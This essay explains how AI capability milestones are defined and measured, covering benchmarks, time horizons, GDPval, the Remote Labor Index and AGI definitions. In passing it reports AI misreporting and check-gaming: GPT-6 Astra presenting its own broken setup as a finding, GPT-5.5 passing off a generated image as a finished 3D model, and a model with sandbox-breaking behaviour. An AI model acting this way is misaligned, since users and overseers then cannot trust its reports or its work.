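# How to define capability milestones in AI development

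## What a capability milestone is and what it is for

A capability milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of ability that people think will matter when an AI system first reaches it. "A computer beats the world chess champion" was one for decades. A more recent one is "An AI system finishes half a day's programming without supervision." Forecasters, companies, governments and researchers all define milestones like these, and they often argue about whether one has been reached. Many of these arguments turn out to be about what the milestone means rather than what the machines can do.

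### The basic terms

A *capability* is something a system can do under given conditions, whether or not anybody asks for it. A person who can drive keeps that capability while the car sits in the garage. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare one system with another or with last year's. The written part of a driving test is a benchmark for learner drivers. Like most benchmarks, it measures ability imperfectly, since a learner can score well and still drive badly in the rain.

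An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. An agent asked for a cheap train ticket to Lyon searches the timetable, looks at the fares, tries a different day and fills in the form. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and error handling. In this example, it opens the browser, keeps a note of the days already tried and reloads the page when it freezes. The harness is easy to overlook, but it greatly affects what the model can do. The safety research group Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), reports that publicly available models did what looked like three to twelve months of useful software work in a purpose-built harness, and that they do not perform this well in fairly basic harnesses. A claim that a model can do a task is therefore incomplete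 unless it specifies the harness.

A child who wants to ride a roller coaster can illustrate the last three terms. The pencil marks that record the child's height on the door frame at home are a *trend*, one measure taken repeatedly over time. Being big enough for the roller coaster is the *milestone*. The line at 120 centimetres on the board by the gate is the *threshold*, the value on a measure at which the milestone counts as reached. The operator drew the line there because the ride needs a rule. Nothing special happens to the child at 120 centimetres, and an operator with a different ride would draw the line at a different height.

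### Four uses, four definitions

People use milestones to give forecasts a target, trigger safeguards or contracts, guide planning, and describe the past. The earlier example of a half day of programming could be defined for each of these uses.

Two people who bet on the date of a milestone need wording that a stranger could use to settle the bet, so they have reason to choose a public number. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes one called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. "METR reports a horizon of four hours at 50% success" is narrow and a bit artificial, but it would settle the bet. Such precision also lets a forecaster find out that she was wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions on 14 January 2026, and about a month later she wrote in her newsletter, Planned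 Obsolescence, that the ones about software engineering already felt much too conservative. A vague forecast can't be checked this way. When the AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a sharper definition before it could put a probability on the claim (about 6%).

For a company that has promised stronger security once agents can work unsupervised for half a day, recognizing the milestone late is worse than recognizing it early. It would want to know what the model can do in the best harness anyone is likely to build, and one success in ten attempts might be enough to act on. A milestone in a contract also needs someone to decide whether it has been met. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products lasts until OpenAI says it has reached artificial general intelligence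 (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an expert panel must verify any such declaration under the agreement as the two companies revised it in October 2025, and asks how the panel is supposed to decide. Within months of the revision, the policy analyst Dean Ball was claiming that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's own definition, and Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, was among those who disagreed.

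The manager of a software team can ignore both the public number and the worst case. She needs to know whether agents finish her team's half-day jobs often enough to be worth checking their work. A horizon at 50% success is a poor guide to that. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) relays METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model completes about a third every time, another third some of the time, and the rest never. Retrying helps only with the middle group. For planning, the most useful definition may be a private one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) uses tasks from its writer's own work, such as rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with over forty parameters, and counts a task as completed only if the writer would want to use the result. Nobody could run a betting market on that definition,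 but it suits the question the writer had.

Milestones can also mark past changes. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling AI agents slop. Two months later he compared the new ones to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin explains the change by saying that the chance of a mistake at any single step had dropped far enough to make delegating a well-specified task quicker than doing it oneself. That is a reasonable milestone for a historian, and it concerns what people did with the systems more than how the systems scored. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, shows no matching jump in those two months; on Wiblin's reading, it had been climbing at the same faster pace since September 2024. But he chose this threshold in hindsight, which a forecaster cannot do.

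So the milestone of a half day of programming could be reached on four different dates. The safety team's version would probably be reached first and the manager's last, perhaps by a year or more, even though they agree on all the facts.

### Turing's test, chess and the AI effect

AI researchers have replaced large questions with smaller, testable ones since the field began. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with "Can machines think?" but dropped the question within a paragraph, because settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game he proposed instead, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who must work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

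Turing also gave a threshold and a date. He thought that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes, compared with 50% by guessing. He considered it a very strong objection that a machine might fail the test while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. He answered only that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Passing his test is therefore informative, but failing it may not be. The same is true of many later milestones, though nobody has said so.

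Turing also made a less quoted forecast that by the end of the century, the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. The history of chess suggests otherwise. Chess had long served as a stand-in for thought, but after IBM's program Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, it promptly lost its importance in discussions of intelligence, according to Scientific American. The same happened to Turing's own game. The magazine notes that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, the result barely made the news.

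The *AI effect* is people's tendency to stop counting a problem as one that takes intelligence once a machine solves it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the border of "real" intelligence to keep something for themselves. Another explanation is that they have learned something about the test. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine's exam score does not support the conclusions that the same score would support about a person. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly remember next week what a client said today, but evaluators have to check this separately for a language model.

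The second explanation seems clearly better for chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, and people were right to notice that. The explanation fits less well as systems get broader, and at some point "that didn't really need intelligence" starts to sound like a reflex. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two explanations apart after a system has passed, which is a good reason to write down beforehand what passing would show.

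### Newman's cycle, and what a better milestone needs

Steve Newman, a software engineer, described the pattern as a loop in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 post on his blog Second Thoughts. Somebody proposes a test that no mechanical method seems able to pass, and somebody else writes a program that passes it. Because people understand how the program works, the mystery disappears, and everyone agrees that the test never required intelligence. Then they look for a new test and complain about moving goalposts.

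Newman proposes asking how close AI is to changing the world instead of when "true AI" has arrived. He mentions that milestones can also focus effort, as prize competitions do, but sets that use aside. For his purpose, a milestone should be clear, easy to evaluate, and indicative of real effects on the economy and society. It should bear directly on the question of interest rather than on an easier proxy, and it should have no degenerate solutions, meaning ways to satisfy the words while missing the point.

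A degenerate solution meets a milestone's wording but not its intent. Newman's example is the first published book of fiction by an AI. A program called Racter reached that milestone in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and poetry that hardly anyone would have printed had a person written them. Milestones of the form "first time an AI does X" nearly always allow such solutions. Proxies such as chess and the bar exam fail in another way. Testers choose them because the domain is closed and the marking is easy, but a method that works nowhere else can succeed in a closed domain. Newman observes that GPT-4 passed the bar exam even though it lacked the memory and the reliable extended reasoning that legal practice demands.

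All of this suggests testing AI on real work, but Newman admits he cannot solve one problem with doing so. Open-source software projects keep public lists of bugs and requests; one popular project had 1,654 open when he wrote. The share of these that an AI can resolve would be a poor milestone, because once AI can resolve a certain kind of request, somebody will use it to do so, and those requests will leave the list. Only requests that AI still cannot resolve will remain, so the score will stay near zero however good the systems become. Newman calls such milestones self-polluting. Counting the *closed* requests that AI handled alone would avoid this problem, but the count would be a late and noisy measure of AI tools in general and would not show whether a particular new model is any good.

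Newman thought only two of the milestones he tried met every requirement: acing the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is an odd choice, because he had argued that exams are unreliable proxies. Completing a software project that takes a skilled programmer a chosen number of hours, another of his candidates, has arguably held up better. The number of hours can be adjusted, and METR's time horizon is built on much the same idea. Newman also foresaw that such a milestone would be slow to measure, since timing one person on a one-month task takes a month for each data point. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the best systems had effectively reached the top of METR's scale, because nobody had managed to build standardised tasks long enough to challenge them.

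### Why the definition matters more as the date gets closer

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra writes that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast of how long it will take. For example, she defines AI research as fully automated if the leading company's technical progress would slow by less than 25% without any of its technical staff, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary.

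The exact threshold of a milestone matters more when the milestone is close. If the length of task that agents can handle is now *h* and doubles every *D* months, it will reach *H* after *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. With *h* at 16 hours and *D* at four months, in line with the figures Wiblin gives, a milestone at one working week (40 hours) is about five months away, and one at a working month (160 hours) is about thirteen months away, two and a half times as long. If agents could only manage one-minute tasks, the same milestones would be roughly 45 and 53 months away. The gap is eight months in both cases, but in the second it makes the wait only about 18% longer. These estimates assume that the doubling continues, which is not guaranteed.

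Cotra's own guesses spread out in the same way. She expects AI systems to be able to advance AI research without people, however slowly, within a couple of years. A couple of years after that, losing the AIs might hurt progress more than losing the people, and within one more year removing the people would speed up progress. Any of these milestones could be called the automation of AI research, so the same forecaster's estimate could be reported as two, four or five years.

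Some changes of wording make less difference. Redwood Research gives AI about a 30% chance of reaching the second of those levels by the end of 2028, and about a 26% chance of reaching a much stricter one, where firing everybody would slow progress by only about 5%. The exact threshold matters less to somebody who expects AI to pass quickly from one level to the next.

The form of the question can also affect forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose answers changed enormously depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. Some disagreements remain however carefully a milestone is worded. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI could keep itself going and growing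 if every human died. They understand the milestone in the same way, but Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent and Lee believes it might never happen.

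## Choosing the property: usefulness, accessibility, autonomy or generality

Cotra and Lee at least had the same milestone in mind, whereas people who argue over whether AI has "arrived" often mean different properties of it. An accountant may mean that a chatbot saves her an hour a day, while her brother means that their father has started using one. Both can be right, but neither claim establishes whether the newest model can do something that last year's could not.

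*Usefulness* is the value a system adds to a given piece of work, after subtracting the effort of instructing the system and checking and fixing its output. *Accessibility* covers who can use a capability, what they have to pay, and what skill and set-up they need. *Autonomy* can mean how much of a task a system can complete without human help (*autonomous capability*) or how much people let it do without their approval (*granted autonomy*). *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade it separately from how well the system does each task.

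| Property | Something to observe | A milestone stated in those terms |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Minutes a person saves on a task, counting briefing, checking and redoing | Trying the agent first saves our team time on half-day programming jobs |
| Accessibility | The lowest price, and the steps a specified kind of user must take, to get a set result | A shopkeeper who can't program can get half a day's programming done for $20 |
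| Autonomy | Share of tasks that the system completes with no human step | The agent finishes half of a fixed set of half-day jobs alone |
| Generality | Number of unrelated kinds of work in which one system meets a fixed standard | One agent does acceptable half-day jobs in programming, law and design |

All four milestones concern half a day's work, but AI could reach some of them years before the others.

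### Changes in one property at a time

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly available, but its safeguards block requests such as writing code to exploit a security hole, and an older model answers instead. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can put the same request to Claude Mythos 5.2 and get the new model's answer. So "AI can do this" was true on the same day that "anyone can get AI to do this" was false. Access can also shrink. On its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic apologised that an earlier model, Fable 5, had become unavailable, and later announced its return.

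In robotics, ability can far exceed usefulness. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A sudden drop in the price of robot arms would raise the share even if robots' abilities didn't improve.

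The autonomy that users grant models can fall even as the models improve. In its samples of Claude conversations, Anthropic classes a conversation as *directive* when the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth. The directive share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, according to Anthropic (2026). The company suggests that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have led people to work alongside the model. Using the directive share to measure AI capability would therefore have shown a decline that autumn when none had occurred.

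A system can also become more autonomous without becoming much more useful. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in his field, get the data and write a paper. The paper estimates, for example, that company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick spent less than an hour on it and thinks people would have needed months. But no human, including Mollick, has fully checked its 182 pages, so it's hard to say how useful the paper is.

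Generality is the hardest of the four to isolate, since a system that can do a new kind of work usually becomes useful to someone. Still, most users may not notice the new ability. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, which Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%. That is a large gain on work far from what chatbots usually do, but the blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects that the model won't be appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

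### ChatGPT's release as a change in access

The most famous AI milestone of recent years, the release of ChatGPT, was mostly a change in accessibility. OpenAI made it available as a free web page on 30 November 2022. It was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished its basic training early that year. Developers could already pay to use closely related models through OpenAI's programming interface, and had been using an ancestor, GPT-3, this way since 2020. Few people outside the field had heard of these models, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

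OpenAI had also trained the model further to hold a conversation, so the change wasn't purely one of access. But much of the effect of that training was to reduce the skill a user needed, which also counts as accessibility on the definition above. A beginner could now ask a plain question and say so if the answer missed the point. A forecaster tracking how many people could get a computer to write a decent letter, for free and without any training of their own, had strong reason to mark the day, while one tracking only benchmark scores had little.

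*2026*, an essay by the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits the "ChatGPT moment" to pre-training, the stage in which a model gains knowledge from huge amounts of text. Pre-training was necessary, but it can't explain the timing, because GPT-3 had also been pre-trained more than two years earlier.

### When an agent is worth using

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Instructing an agent takes her 5 minutes and checking its work takes 10. If the work is no good, she throws it away and does the task herself. When the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the time she can expect to spend, in minutes, is

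15 + 60(1 − *p*)

This is less than 60 once *p* exceeds 25%. With an agent that fails half the time, the task would take her 45 minutes on average, so she should use it. If checking takes 40 minutes instead, the expected time becomes 45 + 60(1 − *p*), and *p* has to exceed 75%. The task would then take her 75 minutes on average with the same agent, so she would do better to ignore it. In general, the agent saves time when its success rate is higher than the time for instructing and checking divided by the time the task takes a person.

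Close to that break-even point, a small gain in *p* is enough to change what a sensible person does. With the 40-minute check, raising *p* from 70% to 80% cuts the expected time from 63 minutes to 57. A chart of success rates would show only a continued rise there. That fits Wiblin's explanation of why Karpathy changed his mind.

Faster checking can have the same effect with no change in the model. At a 50% success rate, cutting the check from 40 minutes to 10 turns a loss of 15 minutes into a saving of 15. Programmers can often write automatic tests that do much of the checking. Lawyers have no equivalent for a legal memo, so they might reasonably wait for a much better agent than a programmer would.

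The calculation holds only if checking catches every failure. Suppose instead that one failure in ten slips through and takes 40 hours to fix later. With the 10-minute check and an 80% success rate, the expected time rises from 27 minutes to 15 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 2,400), or about 74 minutes, which is worse than having no agent. The original calculation also leaves out the mistakes that people make and don't catch.

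### GDPval and the missing economic effects

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval includes a version of this calculation based on real data. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. They worked in 44 mostly digital occupations, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then rank the model's product against the human one without being told which is which. On the 220 public tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

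On those 220 tasks, doing the work took an expert 404 minutes on average and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. Dividing one by the other gives a break-even success rate of about 27%, and the results for OpenAI's own models fall on either side of it:

| Model | Win rate against the expert | Speed-up, counting only the model's working time | Speed-up after one attempt, a review and any redoing |
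|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o worked 327 times faster than an expert and would have slowed the expert down.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. GPT-5's speed-up then rises to 1.39, while GPT-4o's falls to 0.46. But their formula assumes that every new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If METR's rule of thumb applies here and there are some tasks a model never manages, the expert would spend a long time reviewing failed attempts at them.

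The speed-ups also leave out the time it takes to write the request. By the same formula, GPT-5's advantage disappears if writing the request takes more than about 44 minutes, which seems plausible for a seven-hour job. The requests in GDPval are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length and left the model to work out where to look. But counting only outright wins as successes is harsh. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing entries again most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 3% of these losing entries catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud, and the formula doesn't account for the harm such errors could cause.

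Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with human experts on GDPval, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. It explained that benchmarks need clean, closed tasks that evaluators can run often and mark automatically, while real jobs are messier. The point about automatic marking doesn't fit GDPval very well, because human experts produce its main score, but the point about clean tasks fits better. Epoch's writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for an article he had already written, sent it about forty comments over two rounds, and then decided he would rather start again. The time he spent instructing and checking the model was therefore added to the time needed to do the work himself.

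Epoch has since made the trial more systematic. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI systems on Epoch's regular work by the standards it sets for employees. The top systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if it had come from a colleague. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. Catching such a mistake takes effort because the checker has to understand the experiment. By contrast, Fable 5.1 gets basic charts right on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped them from the test and now partly automates them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2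 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models and found that none met the employee standard.

This supports Epoch's view that a benchmark can overstate what AI does for an office, but it doesn't settle why the wider economy has responded so little. Epoch's standard is close to full automation, and an agent that falls well short of it can still save time. Another explanation, which Patwardhan and colleagues raise, is slow adoption. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after they were working. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and two months is little time for parity to show up in the statistics.

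Another complaint is that fields shouldn't be selected by their share of GDP. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because many tasks can't justify the price of the strongest models. Their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate in favour of chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and others where they expect those models to matter most. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it would be a worse measure than GDPval of usefulness to the average office worker.

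### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's graders compare two products. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also consider whether a reasonable client would accept the work, a standard closer to a real transaction. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers on the platform Upwork had already been paid to do, including animated advertisements, floor plans, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the majority judges the AI's work at least as good. The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing with the client,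 and anything whose results take a long time to judge.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is at 41.3% on the leaderboard of 10 November, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). The Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so 41.3% can double only once more, and that trend will soon end however much the models improve.

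Some of the rise comes from changes to the set-up. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July they had $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Better models clearly account for much of the rest, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in the newer set-up.

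The July tests also showed how easily a failure can get past a quick check. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator. The actual 3D model was a malformed lump, which a checker would discover only by opening the file.

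The break-even rule can turn an automation rate into a measure of usefulness. For a project that takes 11.5 hours, a success rate of 2.5% means that trying the agent first saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less than about 17 minutes. At 15.8% the limit is 1.8 hours, and at 41.3% it is about 4.75 hours. These figures treat the overall success rate as the chance of success on a typical project. That is rough but defensible, because the Center found that success did not fall as projects got longer. For the same reason, it thinks time horizons are a poor fit for this kind of work. By this reckoning, agents went from almost useless to worth trying for a lot of freelance work within about a year.

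Cost complicates judgments of usefulness. At a 15.8% success rate, one attempt at a $200 project is worth about $32 on average, before the cost of checking. Fable 5 was allowed to spend up to $150. At a 41.3% success rate, an attempt is worth about $83. Computing costs hardly mattered in the GDPval study, where GPT-5 used less than a dollar's worth of computing per task, but they may now determine whether the strongest agents are worth using. OpenAI is competing on cost, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays its claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. However, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, so time spent instructing and checking it may offset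 part of the saving.

### From single tasks to national productivity

Anthropic, whose Economic Index tracks how people use Claude, has tried to estimate the combined effect of such savings. It earlier estimated that widespread use of AI could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years, roughly doubling the usual rate. That figure didn't account for tasks the AI fails to complete correctly. Anthropic (2026) adjusted for these failures using conversations from November 2025, and the estimate fell to 1.2 points for the kinds of tasks people bring to the Claude website and 1.0 for the harder ones that businesses send through its programming interface.

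So failures reduce the gain by a third or more, and the true loss is probably bigger. Anthropic multiplies the time saved on a task by the chance of success, which seems to treat a failure as saving nothing. But in the earlier example, a failure adds 15 minutes of instructing and checking to the full hour. At a success rate of 25%, Anthropic's method would still show about 11 minutes saved per task, when the person saves no time overall. The estimate could also be too high because Claude judged its own success and because people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to manage. On the other hand, the models in the sample (mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5) are now a year old, and better models would save more time.

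### Suleyman's money test and Sequoia's "figure things out"

Some people in the industry would rather have a practical milestone than argue about AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's work on its own AI models, proposed *artificial capable intelligence* in 2023 as a stage between today's narrower systems and AGI. An AI passes his test if it starts with $100,000 and makes $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, with very little human help, regardless of how or whether it thinks. It would have to research the market, find a product, deal with manufacturers and sell the goods.

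Unlike most definitions of AGI, the test has a number and a deadline. But there are obvious ways to pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. A gambler who stakes $100,000 on fair bets will reach $1 million about one time in ten, so a single success is weak evidence of ability, especially if a company runs twenty agents and announces the best one. An agent could make the money by cheating its customers. The test is also self-polluting in Newman's sense, because its difficulty depends on the competition. If thousands of sellers use the same agent, they will compete away one another's profits, so improvements in AI make the test harder.

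Mollick tried a smaller version, asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service for equipment sellers that lists the parks and water projects local governments are planning. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick says the plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of his MBA students. The model estimated a 20–40% chance of success. He stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would charge people for something poor.

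Nobody knows whether the system would have passed Suleyman's test. Running the test properly requires someone to let an AI take money from strangers, so the result depends partly on how much autonomy people grant the AI. The lack of a public success is therefore weak evidence that no system could pass. The test would be a decent milestone for autonomous commercial work if it included repeated trials, counted profit after costs, and listed what the human may do. It would still be a poor milestone for generality, since running a shop is one kind of job.

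In an essay, Sequoia Capital defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and concludes that coding agents and others like them are already AGI. It says such a system needs knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and the ability to keep trying until something works, and that the last of these arrived with the coding agents of late 2025. Its main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, switches to conference talks, compares the speakers' social media accounts, and after 31 minutes has one name and a draft email.

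Persistence of this kind is a useful ability. But the definition has no threshold, because it doesn't specify how often the agent must succeed, at what, or who checks. The story ends with the email, before anyone learns whether the candidate was interested or whether the agent had passed over a better one because she seldom posts online. Sequoia admits that agents still make things up and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction, and it thinks they can work reliably for about half an hour. One could call that AGI, but the term would then cover much less than most people expect.

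The writers say openly, "We are investors," and call their definition functional rather than technical. This doesn't make the definition wrong, but Sequoia makes money when start-ups grow, and the essay urges founders to build on these agents now. A definition that the agents already meet suits that purpose better than a stricter one would.

The essay also offers a more substantive test, which is whether you can hire the agent. It lists products that it says already function as a legal associate, a security tester, a recruiter and a mathematician. An employer could make the test strict by asking whether she would pay the agent's full cost while supervising it no more than a new hire. Passing would be good evidence that the agent is useful in that job, but much weaker evidence of generality, because most of Sequoia's examples are separate products for separate professions.

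## Milestones defined by human-level intelligence

Definitions of AGI require much more breadth than Sequoia's hiring test, which an agent can pass by doing one job. In a 1997 paper on military technology, Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

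Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this definition does not specify which tasks or which people. The definition also does not specify which tools the machine and the people may use.

Later definitions differ on these questions and on what counts as an achievement. To evaluate a system that keeps a company's books, an evaluator might check whether it does the job better than the people paid to do it, how it ranks among trained bookkeepers, whether it has the mental abilities of an educated adult, or how efficiently it learned bookkeeping. Each approach is based on a well-known definition, and a system could do well on one and badly on another.

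### Paid work: OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, an evaluator would compare AI with workers in each occupation, and would have to decide whether "most" means most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. The evaluator would also have to decide whether physical work counts, since a system without hands can do bookkeeping but not bricklaying. OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that the company didn't mean to include physical work. The definition also doesn't specify whether AI must outperform average workers or excellent ones, or whether those workers may use AI themselves.

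Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, and they accept that economic value gives evaluators something to measure. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value. The definition also seems to require AI to be doing the work already. A system might be able to do a company's accounting even if the law forbids the company to rely on it.

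Forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether the question is about ability or actual automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and staff revised, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the report, the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. The wording may also account for some of the 69-year gap, since the report notes that framing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

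### Rank among skilled people: Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions and proposed a grid that grades systems by performance and separates narrow systems from general ones. An *Emerging* system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A *Competent* system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an *Expert* system reaches at least the 90th, and an *Exceptional* system reaches at least the 99th. A *Superhuman* system outperforms everyone. Deep Blue, the chess program, counts as Exceptional but narrow. The researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

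The grid can turn some arguments about AGI into disagreements about levels. Two writers who claimed in 2023 that language models already were AGI had something like the Emerging level in mind. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best fits most older definitions and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. The labels can still confuse people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that the framework placed current systems in competent narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI", but Morris and colleagues had classified them as Emerging AGI.

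"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues don't specify the set of tasks, and their two rules for passing can conflict. They require a general system to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, but they also write that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it isn't an AGI at that level. A system that managed 95% of the tasks but couldn't follow the plot of a film would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The researchers expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they leave the number to future research.

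They also leave open whether the human competitors may use tools. For example, they would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. That comparison is sensible for judging whether to put the car on the road. In bookkeeping, however, the same approach could mean that an AI has to beat people who already use a similar AI, so the threshold would rise with every new model.

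A system's rating can also depend on how easily people can use it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users struggled to write prompts that produced its best images.

The framework grades autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher grades possible but doesn't require anyone to use them. An AI rated Exceptional at bookkeeping could still be used as a tool that fills in one column when asked.

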